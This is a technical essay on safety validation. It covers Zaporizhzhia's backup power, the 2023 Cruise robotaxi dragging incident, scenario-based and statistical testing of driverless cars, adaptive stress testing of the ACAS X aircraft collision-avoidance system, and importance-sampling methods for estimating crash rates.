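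The plant lasted 30 days on its generators because it could service them and bring in more fuel. The stress test report gave each generator a design limit of 250 hours without servicing, and the plant had to cover 720. In October it was rotating its 20 generators, with eight running, nine on standby and three under maintenance, according to United24 Media's *IAEA Urges Swift Power Restoration*. With eight running at a time, sharing the load equally would have meant 288 hours for each generator, so the plant could not have lasted 30 days without maintenance. It had enough fuel for 20 days at the start, according to NucNet's *IAEA confirms backup onsite power sufficient for 20 days*, and regular deliveries later kept the reserve above ten days.

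The episode did not test the 18-hour margin or any of the cliff edges, because the generators never all stopped. It was also easier than the case in the stress test, since the reactors had been shut down for three years and produced far less heat. UN News (2025) reported that the IAEA still warned that fuel could melt in a complete blackout if nobody restored power in time. According to *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026), a page by the Dutch nuclear regulator ANVS, the fuel would have melted slowly by September 2026. Staff would have had time to repair lines, refuel generators or pump water into the pools.

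The war did undermine the assumptions about restoring power. The 2011 report listed several sources that could help if the diesel generators failed, including a nearby thermal power station, hydroelectric stations at Dnipro and Kakhovka, and other high-voltage lines. Each was a reasonable backup against an equipment fault or a storm, but the war threatened all of them at once. The Kakhovka station was gone by the summer of 2023, after its dam was destroyed. In 2025, Russia and Ukraine negotiated for weeks before engineers could start repairing the main line, according to World Nuclear News' *External power restored to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant after 30 days*. The stress test gave a sound estimate of t_d, but nobody could have calculated t_r from the plant's properties.

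The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant lost outside power for the twentieth time on 20 June 2026, and its diesel generators started again, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026). With no backup failure in twenty losses, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 14 per cent per loss. That bound assumes that the generators' reliability has not changed, but Ukrainian officials warned during the 2025 outage that the equipment was wearing out and that scheduled repairs were impossible, as Ukrinform reported in *Ukraine warns of ‘critical risk’ at Zaporizhzhia NPP*.

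## The Cruise robotaxi crash of 2023 and the limits of scenario lists

Developers of driverless cars mostly work from a list of situations that a car may meet on the road. This list is far longer than that of a nuclear operator, who can ask what happens when each of a few vital functions stops. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped for a fraction of a second and then drove on with her underneath.

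The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator, with parts of Exponent's analysis blacked out.

### From the green light to the final stop

At 9:29 p.m., the empty taxi was waiting at a red light with a human-driven Nissan on its left. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated across Market Street. A pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the taxi's lane. The Nissan's driver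 fled.

The safety engineer Koopman (2024) merged the timelines in the two reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The main events follow, with times counted from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Taxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | about 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane | about 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 |
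| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The taxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers another stop | slowing |
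| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

### Whether the taxi could have stopped in time

The taxi's sensors had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. While she stood in front of the Nissan, the software predicted paths for her and the car that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either path would cross the taxi's own, and had no rule for assessing what might happen if the woman and the Nissan collided.

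When the woman landed, the taxi was 6.55 metres from the point where it would hit her. To stop from a speed v within a distance d, a car needs an average deceleration of v²/2d. At 18.4 mph (8.23 metres per second), that is about 5.2 m/s², roughly half the acceleration of gravity, which ordinary brakes can achieve. Allowing for the delay in the brake system, Exponent calculated that her landing was the last moment when braking could have avoided contact. The software sent the braking command 0.53 seconds later, with about 2 metres left.

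Exponent nevertheless states in its summary that the taxi might not have avoided her even if the software had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with the firm's own calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment when the taxi could have braked in time. The conclusion is sounder for human drivers, who typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and, at this speed, a little over a second to brake. That total of 3.1 to 4.2 seconds exceeds the 2.9 seconds available.

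Koopman also criticises the taxi's behaviour before anything went wrong. It gained 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower taxi would have had more time when she came back into its lane.

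### Why the taxi drove on

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was after a frontal collision with a person, but pulled over to clear the road after a milder side impact.

The software located the impact using the woman's last tracked position. The taxi's body hid most of her from the lidars, which measure distance with laser light. They detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

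A second error was also necessary. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover is supposed to end, so it did not need to move. But the software's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not treat the taxi's position as a place to stop.

The failure to recognise the object as a pedestrian made no difference at this point, because the collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person. The woman's legs were in view of a left-side camera throughout. Remote operators in Arizona connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over.

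The software could have continued the pullover for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The car stopped after 20 feet (6 metres) because the woman's body held back one of the wheels, and a check on the car's own condition detected that the wheels were turning by different amounts. The check limited the harm, but it did not identify that the car was dragging her.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The outcome resulted from the combination of a hidden body, a visible leg and a wrong label on a map, none of which would have caused it alone.

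### What the investigations left open

Neither report establishes whether Cruise's hazard analysis or tests had covered this chain of events. Quinn Emanuel left the assessment of the company's safety processes to people with engineering expertise, and Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems from its review.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Cruise's engineers had plainly considered hitting a person, because the software had an emergency stop for that case. They may not have considered that the sensors could place the person on the wrong side of the bumper. Koopman quotes staff who called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". According to another internal statement, nobody could reasonably expect the woman to flip over the neighbouring car and land in the taxi's lane. These remarks are weak evidence of what the staff had tested, because they were made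 after the crash.

After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating similar situations, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software of 950 cars and wrote an update that would have kept the taxi stationary.

This suggests that the simulator could already model what happened but that the tests had not included that situation. However, the recall report gives no details of the simulations, so Cruise may first have had to add the lidars' blind area near the bumper to the simulator.

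The recall was Cruise's second that year over a rare situation. The first, described in Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), concerned software that could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles. Cruise had introduced the problem in a January release and removed it with a March update, after which it determined that the scenario would not recur.

### How scenario-based testing works

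Testers begin with the operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is meant to drive, such as city streets by day and night but not in snow. They then describe scenarios at three levels of detail, which Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*, set out:

- A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "the car ahead suddenly brakes".
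- A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range of values and a probability distribution.
- A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, so that a simulator or a test track can run it.

The braking example is in United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping. It has five parameters: the speed of each car, the gap between the cars, the hardest braking of the car ahead and how quickly that braking builds up. With 20 values for each parameter, the logical scenario yields 20⁵, or 3.2 million, concrete scenarios.

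To turn the runs into an estimate of risk, engineers need to know how often each combination occurs. If P(x) is the probability of a combination x, and h(x) is the chance of harm that the simulator gives for it, the chance of harm in the scenario is

Σ P(x) × h(x).

Multiplying the parameters' separate probabilities can give a badly wrong estimate of P(x). Short gaps are common in slow traffic and high speeds are common on motorways, but a short gap at high speed is much rarer than multiplying their probabilities would imply.

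Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models*, estimated such joint probabilities from nearly 18 million recordings of two braking scenarios in Mercedes-Benz customers' cars. Their method models each parameter's distribution separately from how the parameters depend on one another. It always fitted better than a simpler method that allows only one pattern of dependence, and was competitive with a standard mixture of bell curves.

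This is a large body of evidence about how drivers brake. But the cars sent a report only when their assistance systems detected a critical situation, so dangers that those systems missed left no record. A braking scenario also can't produce a pedestrian falling from the roof of a neighbouring car, whatever values are chosen, so somebody has to write another functional scenario for that event.

Koopman, Kane and Black note in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) that developers can simulate a known rare event instead of waiting for it to happen again. Simulation does not reduce the miles someone must drive to discover the event, although ordinary cars with human drivers can collect much of that data.

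They also warn of the "pesticide paradox", a term from software testing. If engineers rerun the same tests and fix faults until the system passes, they remove only the faults that those tests can find. A slightly different situation may still cause a failure.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise even when a vehicle's equipment works as designed, as the Cruise robotaxi's equipment did. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

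| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers confirm that the system copes | Engineers change the design, restrict its use or show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Unknown | Needs no action, but nobody can yet count on it | Engineers search for these scenarios and estimate the risk from those they have not found |

Much of the work is moving scenarios out of the two hazardous areas. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the design. In San Francisco, these included a person low on the ground, close to the bumper and mostly hidden from the lidars. Before 2 October the scenario was in the unknown and hazardous area, unless Cruise had already found it. After the crash Cruise knew about the scenario, and its update was meant to make it safe.

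ISO 21448 recommends driving on real roads and running long tests with whole fleets to explore unknown scenarios, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). Engineers then have to estimate the risk from scenarios they did not find and argue that it is acceptably low.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Suppose that one type of hazard occurs at random with a rate of p per mile. Over n miles, the expected number of occurrences is pn, and the chance of seeing none is

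e^(−pn).

Setting this to 5 per cent gives the rule of three.

Quinn Emanuel's report describes the crash as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over 5 million miles of driving. If the hazard occurs once in 10 million miles, pn is 0.5, and Cruise had about a 61 per cent chance of driving 5 million miles without encountering it. If it occurs once in 100 million miles, the chance was about 95 per cent.

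A hazard this rare per mile can still occur regularly across a large fleet. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would encounter it on average once every three and a half months to three years. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the crash an "edge case" the next day, and the company kept the fleet running.

The formula needs a value for p, which nobody has for a hazard that is still unknown. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, avoids this problem. It uses the number of types that have turned up exactly once. If engineers have sorted N incidents into types, and f₁ of those types contain a single incident, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about

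f₁/N.

The reasoning takes two steps. Let qᵢ be the share of all incidents that belong to type i. The next incident is new if it belongs to a type absent from the first N, which has an average probability of

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᴺ.

The expected number of types that appear exactly once is Σ Nqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing this by N gives almost the same sum as before, but with an exponent of N − 1 instead of N. So if 30 types appear exactly once in a log of 200 incidents, we can expect about 15 per cent of future incidents to be of types not yet in the log.

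The estimate is no use with very few incidents. Cruise had one pedestrian injury, so f₁/N was 1. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide incidents into types. "Collision with a pedestrian" may soon contain many cases, while "collision with a pedestrian thrown from the left who lands with one leg raised" will probably never contain more than one. A useful type groups incidents that a single design change would fix, but engineers may not know which incidents those are until they have investigated.

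### Koopman's heavy tail

Koopman has long argued that the rare hazards of driving may form a heavy tail, meaning a great many types that are each extremely rare but together pose a substantial risk. Two imaginary fleets show why this matters. Each has driven 100 million miles, with one dangerous incident per million miles across all hazard types.

| | Few types | Many types |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazard types | 100 | 100,000 |
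| Rate of each type per mile | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Total rate per mile | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Incidents expected so far | 100 | 100 |
| Types seen at least once | about 63 | about 100 |
| Types seen exactly once | about 37 | about 100 |
| Share of the risk still undiscovered | about 37 per cent | about 99.9 per cent |

The last row comes from e^(−pn). For the first fleet, pn is 10⁻⁸ × 10⁸ = 1, and e^(−1) is about 0.37. For the second, pn is 0.001, and e^(−0.001) is about 0.999.

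Suppose that both developers fix every type they have seen, perfectly and without introducing new faults. The first fleet's rate of dangerous incidents falls by 63 per cent. The second developer makes more repairs, about 100 compared with 63, but its fleet's rate falls by only 0.1 per cent. The second fleet would have to drive 100 billion miles for its developer to discover 63 per cent of its risk.

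The two fleets have the same number of incidents, so the crash rate alone cannot distinguish them, but the Good–Turing estimate can. This method takes the fraction of incidents that are the only one of their type as an estimate of the share of risk that is still undiscovered. That fraction is 37% for the first fleet and almost 100% for the second, and both figures match the true share. A developer whose incidents keep differing in type should therefore expect little reduction in risk from fixing them one at a time.

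Real hazards occur at different rates, and the example does not show how heavy the tail is on actual roads. It also assumes that each type of hazard must be discovered and repaired separately. This is the weakest part of the argument, because one design change can cover many types.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath, and that it should briefly wait for a remote operator. The rule applies whether another car threw the person there, or they fell off a scooter or bent down to pick up a phone. Like the European nuclear stress tests, it starts from the dangerous state rather than a list of causes.

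A car that waits after every bump blocks traffic, and San Francisco officials had already complained about stranded Cruise cars obstructing roads and emergency crews. Koopman suspects this criticism encouraged the company to make its cars move again quickly, but he still considers a short wait justified.

### What scenario methods can still do

Scenario lists are still useful when risk is heavy-tailed. If most of the risk comes from a moderate number of recurring hazards, a list will eventually contain most of them. Engineers can also rerun each entry on new versions of the software to check that an old fault has not returned. And once one car has encountered a hazard, its developer can update the whole fleet, whereas human drivers mostly learn from their own mistakes.

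A coverage argument is a reasoned claim that the tests represent the whole operational design domain. An engineer might list the types of road, weather and road user, and show that every combination has at least one test. This can expose an obvious gap, such as having no tests with cyclists at night, but not a dimension missing from the list. For example, even a complete table of roads, weather and road users would not include what has just happened in the next lane.

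Automatic generators can widen the list of scenarios. Hodge and colleagues use one language model to write scenarios for a robot from descriptions of the system, its requirements and its surroundings, and a second model to criticise them. After each simulation, the program either varies a scenario that caused trouble or tries a new one. In their tests, this method produced more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods did. Each scenario still has to become a layout of objects that the simulator can represent.

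Estimates of residual risk set a limit on the harm from everything the list leaves out. ISO 21448 has an example for automatic emergency braking, which can cause a crash from behind if it brakes for no reason. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the engineers take the yearly distance driven by all vehicles, M, and the yearly number of rear-end collisions, A. They then require that false braking be no more frequent than one event per distance

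B = M/A.

If a country's vehicles travel 1 trillion kilometres a year and have 500,000 such collisions, B is 2 million kilometres. By the same statistics as before, the test cars must drive about 6 million kilometres without any false braking to show with 95 per cent confidence that it happens at most once every 2 million kilometres on average. A safety factor of 2 would double the test distance.

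This method lets engineers measure false braking without knowing what might cause it, because they count each time it happens. But rarer events require impractical driving distances, as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation for road deaths. In work funded by the car supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues examined the published ways of reducing the distance. They found that every one had a missing step or another substantial shortcoming, and that none could fully replace road testing.

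ISO 21448 therefore also requires developers to monitor vehicles in use and check whether the estimate made at release was right. An average over all driving can hide the conditions in which that estimate was wrong. If a detector makes 10 mistakes in 9,990 cases in clear weather and 3 in 10 cases on rainy nights, its overall error rate is 0.13 per cent, but its error rate on rainy nights is 30 per cent.

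Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate estimate for each situation. Two kinds of rain, two of wind and two of light, for example, make eight situations. Each estimate comes with an uncertainty of

u = W/(r + W),

where r is the number of observations in that situation and W is a constant, usually 2 when each observation is a success or a failure. After eight observations the uncertainty is 0.2, and after 19,998 it is 0.0001. Engineers can thus distinguish a situation in which the system works well from one in which it has hardly been tried.

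Herd and colleagues applied the method to a program that detects people and vehicles in driving images. They found local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden. But engineers choose the situations in advance, so a hazard that depends on a factor they didn't use to define those situations will be spread thinly across all of them.

### Rules on the credibility of simulations

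Regulators who accept simulated tests need evidence that the tests are credible. UN Regulation 157 also uses a simulation to set the standard. In its traffic examples, a model of an attentive human driver determines which situations the automated system must handle without a collision. The standard therefore depends on how well the model represents attentive drivers.

The UN's broader guidelines for automated driving combine simulation with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring in service. They also require manufacturers to provide evidence that the simulator and the models and data that feed it are credible, according to *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025).

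Koopman helped write UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. The standard centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It does not require a set number of simulated miles. A developer who relies on simulation has to argue that the results are valid for the claim they support, and an independent assessor reviews the argument.

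These rules largely let developers choose their method of proof. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad found no universally accepted standard for building or evaluating virtual toolchains. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar gap in PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles that defines what developers must achieve but not how to verify it.

Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad surveyed partners in a three-year project that compared simulations with track tests of a Volvo XC90. The group was small, with seven people at the main workshop and ten in the survey, but it included carmakers, simulation companies and test-track operators. Participants named 17 practical challenges. Track time was scarce, and with only a few runs of each scenario, they could hardly draw statistically significant conclusions about how well the simulations matched the track tests.

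Simulated sensors often work better than real ones, and an accurate model may have to come from the supplier, who has commercial reasons not to reveal a sensor's limitations. In the Cruise crash, the decisive limitation was what the lidars could detect close to the bumper. To test that, engineers would have had to put a dummy on the ground in front of the car, rather than just compare simulated and real lidar on an open road. They could have run this test without knowing how a person might end up there.

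## Automated search for rare failures in aircraft collision avoidance and driving tests

A list of test scenarios for driverless cars grows only as fast as people can write them. A search program can instead run a simulator many thousands of times, automatically varying the disturbances and concentrating on the combinations that bring the system closest to failure. Researchers first built such a program to test a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A group at the University of Michigan has since developed driving tests in which simulated cars learn when to drive dangerously.

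### TCAS and ACAS X

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks other aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. TCAS has been in use since 1993. It usually issues its advice, called a resolution advisory, 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The systems on the two aircraft exchange messages so that they don't tell both to climb or both to descend.

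The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS because it expected much denser air traffic, in which TCAS would give many unnecessary alerts. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018. By then, engineers had compared the two systems in nearly 6 million simulated encounters and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports that one encounter in about 4,600 ended this way with TCAS and one in about 5,700 with ACAS X.

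These runs estimate the simulated risk well, but they produce failures slowly. An engineer who wants 100 near collisions to study has to simulate about 570,000 encounters.

### An adversary that controls the disturbances

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced a faster method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). A simulated encounter advances one second at a time, and at each step the simulator draws random disturbances. Depending on the simulator, these may include gusts, sensor errors, or a pilot's turns and delays. In adaptive stress testing, a program called the adversary chooses the disturbances instead. It uses reinforcement learning, improving its choices by trial and error to collect a larger numerical reward.

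Almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. An aircraft that suddenly dives at another one just as they pass will hit it whatever the software does. The adversary therefore looks for the most probable path to a failure. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulation, it tries to maximise the product

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

among the paths that end in a near collision. The reward has three parts:

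- If the run ends in a near collision, the adversary receives a fixed bonus, R_E.
- If the run ends without one, it receives −d, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.
- At every earlier step, it receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.

The rewards use logarithms because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities is the logarithm of their product. For example, three disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01, and the natural logarithms of the three probabilities add up to about −4.6, the natural logarithm of 0.01.

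In the basic version of the method, every run without a near collision scored minus infinity, whether the aircraft missed by 600 feet or 6 miles, so the adversary searched largely at random. The distance term penalizes closer misses less, which lets the adversary improve step by step. Once it finds a near collision, it stops losing points for distance and can raise its score only by finding a more probable path.

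### Searching through random seeds

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not see or set. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random number generator through its seed, a starting number that always produces the same "random" disturbances. The adversary chooses one seed for each second of the encounter. To return to an earlier moment, it restarts the simulation and replays the seeds used up to that point.

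The adversary uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play the board game Go. Each simulation has three stages:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, the program follows seeds it has already tried, favouring those that led to high rewards.
2. When it reaches a moment that is not yet in its tree of explored paths, it adds that moment and finishes the run with random seeds.
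3. It adds up the rewards and updates its estimate for each seed along the path.

In the first stage, the program picks the seed a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)),

where Q is the average reward that followed the seed, N(s) is the number of visits to that moment, N(s,a) is the number of times the program chose the seed there, and c is a constant. The second term is large for seeds that it has rarely tried, so one lucky result does not end the exploration. There are far too many seeds to try them all. The program therefore adds new ones gradually, allowing about 25 at a given moment after 100 visits.

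The ACAS X experiments gave the adversary less control than the method allows. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots followed every advisory perfectly, starting five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after any change. The adversary controlled only the pilots' turns and speed throughout, and the rest of their flying when they were not following an advisory. For two-aircraft encounters, the probabilities of these manoeuvres came from a statistical model of American radar data.

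### The near collisions

Lee and colleagues used a tree search with 2,000 simulations per encounter and found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. They also found near collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. When they ran random sampling on a laptop for the same computing time as the tree search, they found no near collisions in 100 two-aircraft encounters.

In one of the near collisions, two aircraft were turning towards each other when ACAS X advised the pilot of the first to climb. During the five seconds before the pilot responded, the aircraft crossed in altitude. The first aircraft therefore started its climb from below the second, and the climb brought them closer together. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilot took another three seconds to respond, which was too long to prevent the near collision 36 seconds into the encounter.

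This outcome had several causes. The turns shortened the time available, and the first pilot had changed altitude twice before the advisory. The failure also depended on the crossing falling within a delay of a few seconds, a coincidence that an engineer writing scenarios by hand could easily miss. Most of the other near collisions also had several causes, including fast turns and pilots who were manoeuvring against the advice when it arrived.

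The radar-based model gives this path a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This figure is useful for comparing similar paths, but it is not the chance of the event, because a density for continuous quantities such as speeds depends on the units.

Some of the failures were less likely in reality than in the model. In several, one aircraft flew level until it was about to pass the other and then suddenly accelerated towards it. Real systems warn pilots about nearby traffic well before they issue an advisory, which makes such a manoeuvre much less likely, but the simulator left out the effect of these warnings. Omitting a mechanism from a simulator can therefore create false failures as well as hide real ones. Tuning ACAS X to prevent these false failures would make it issue more unnecessary alerts in ordinary flight.

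### Searching for differences from TCAS

The team also looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They ran a simulator for each system, using the same seeds, and rewarded the adversary for causing a near collision under ACAS X while keeping the aircraft apart under TCAS. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each, 27,000 in all. Then they swapped the systems and repeated the search.

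| | Paths with a near collision | Starting positions that produced them |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

Counting starting positions gives a better comparison than counting paths, because several paths from the same position may be variants of one failure. ACAS X does better by either count, as it did in the millions of random simulations.

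The examples also show that the improvement has a drawback. ACAS X alerts pilots later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one case, both aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. TCAS issued no advisory and they passed safely. ACAS X issued advisories for both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could do so, and its next advisories brought them back towards each other.

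### A failure found and a failure rate estimated

The 100 encounters started from positions likely to lead to a conflict, and the adversary then used the worst manoeuvres it could find, so the 18 near collisions do not give ACAS X's overall failure rate. With more computing time, the search finds more failures in the same system. When it finds none, either no near collision is possible from that position or the search has missed it.

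The same applies to searches of driving software. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the part of Baidu's Apollo software that plans a car's movements. A program repeatedly altered the behaviour of other vehicles and kept the versions that came closest to causing trouble. In 20,635 tests, it found 520 hazardous behaviours, including collisions and the car getting stuck. The researchers traced these to 15 root causes and wrote patches for four, after which those problems disappeared.

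The program deliberately produced difficult traffic and did not record how likely that traffic was, so the 2.5 per cent obtained by dividing 520 by 20,635 does not estimate how often Apollo would fail on a road. Developers can repair a fault from one good example, but a regulator needs a failure rate to judge whether a car is safer than a human driver. A biased search can provide that rate only if someone corrects for the bias.

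### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes that correction. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary traffic, and let c(x) be the chance that the car crashes in it. The overall chance of a crash is

P = Σ p(x) × c(x).

Now choose another distribution, q(x), in which dangerous situations are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the total unchanged:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × c(x).

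This is an average over situations drawn from q, so a tester can draw n situations from q, add up p(x)/q(x) for the ones that end in a crash, and divide the total by n.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 1,000, and the tested car crashes in 10 per cent of those cases. On one trip in 10,000, another driver runs a red light in front of the tested car, which crashes in half of those cases. It never crashes on other trips. The true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 0.5, or 0.00015 per trip, so a tester would expect only one or two crashes in 10,000 ordinary trips. The table shows the expected result of 10,000 trips drawn from a mixture in which these dangerous events are more common.

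| Situation | p | q | Weight, p/q | Trips | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.9989 | 0.25 | about 4 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous cut-in | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 5,000 | 500 | 1.0 |
| Red-light runner | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.0004 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 0.5 |

The weighted crashes add up to 1.5, and dividing by 10,000 gives the true rate of 0.00015. This estimate is much more precise than one from ordinary trips because it is based on 1,750 crashes.

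The method fails if q is zero for a situation that can cause a crash. Suppose the tester forgets about red-light runners and draws half the trips from cut-ins and half from ordinary driving. The 500 crashes now give a rate of 0.0001, which is a third too low. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 4 per cent, and more trips shrink it further, so the tester becomes more confident in a wrong estimate.

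A very small q is almost as bad. If the tester draws red-light runners once in 100,000 trips, a test of 10,000 trips has about a 90 per cent chance of including none, in which case it will again give about 0.0001. If one appears and causes a crash, its weight is 10, and the estimate rises to 0.0011, seven times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average over many such tests, but any single one is likely to be misleading.

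### Cars that learn when to misbehave

Real traffic has too many situations for anyone to choose q by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose it. The simulated cars around the tested car mostly behave like those in recordings of human driving. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability set by the network.

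The weight of a whole trip is the product of the ratios p/q for every manoeuvre in it. The ratio is 1 whenever the cars behave naturally, so only the few altered moments affect the weight. If thousands of ratios varied, their product would vary greatly from trip to trip.

Crashes are so rare that an ordinary learning program gets almost no useful information from its training runs. The team therefore discarded every moment at which no crash could happen soon and trained only on the rest. In one demonstration, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the steps learned nothing useful.

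The researchers measured speed by the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. For ordinary random testing, that number is about

(1.645/0.3)² / P ≈ 30/P,

which means driving until about 30 crashes have occurred. On a simulated stretch of motorway 400 metres long, the crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test, so ordinary testing needs about 190 million tests.

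| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated motorway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

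The published claim of a 10³ to 10⁵ speed-up covers both the simulations and the track trials. On the tracks, Autoware, an open-source driving program, controlled a real Lincoln MKZ among virtual cars. A computer tracked the real car and moved the virtual ones around it, so collisions with them caused no damage. The larger speed-ups rest on a calculated number of ordinary tests, since the team did not drive 25 million laps for comparison.

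For the 400-metre motorway, the researchers did run the comparison in simulation, with 234 million tests in natural traffic and 3.15 million in accelerated traffic. The weighted crash rates agreed within the precision of the tests, which is good evidence that the weighting works. But at the measured rate, the natural runs would have contained only about 37 crashes, so a type of crash that made up a few per cent of the total could have been missing from the accelerated runs without anyone noticing. The comparison is verification rather than validation, because both sets of tests used the same simulated drivers.

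When the team trained the network on data from its own current behaviour, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed behaviour instead. The track results need similar caution, because 117 or 156 tests may include no example of a crash type that q makes very rare, and the calculated uncertainty would not reflect the omission.

### The assessment method of October 2026

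Members of the same group have since made the accelerated test part of a broader assessment for independent testers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, and *Part II* reports how a recent version of Autoware performed.

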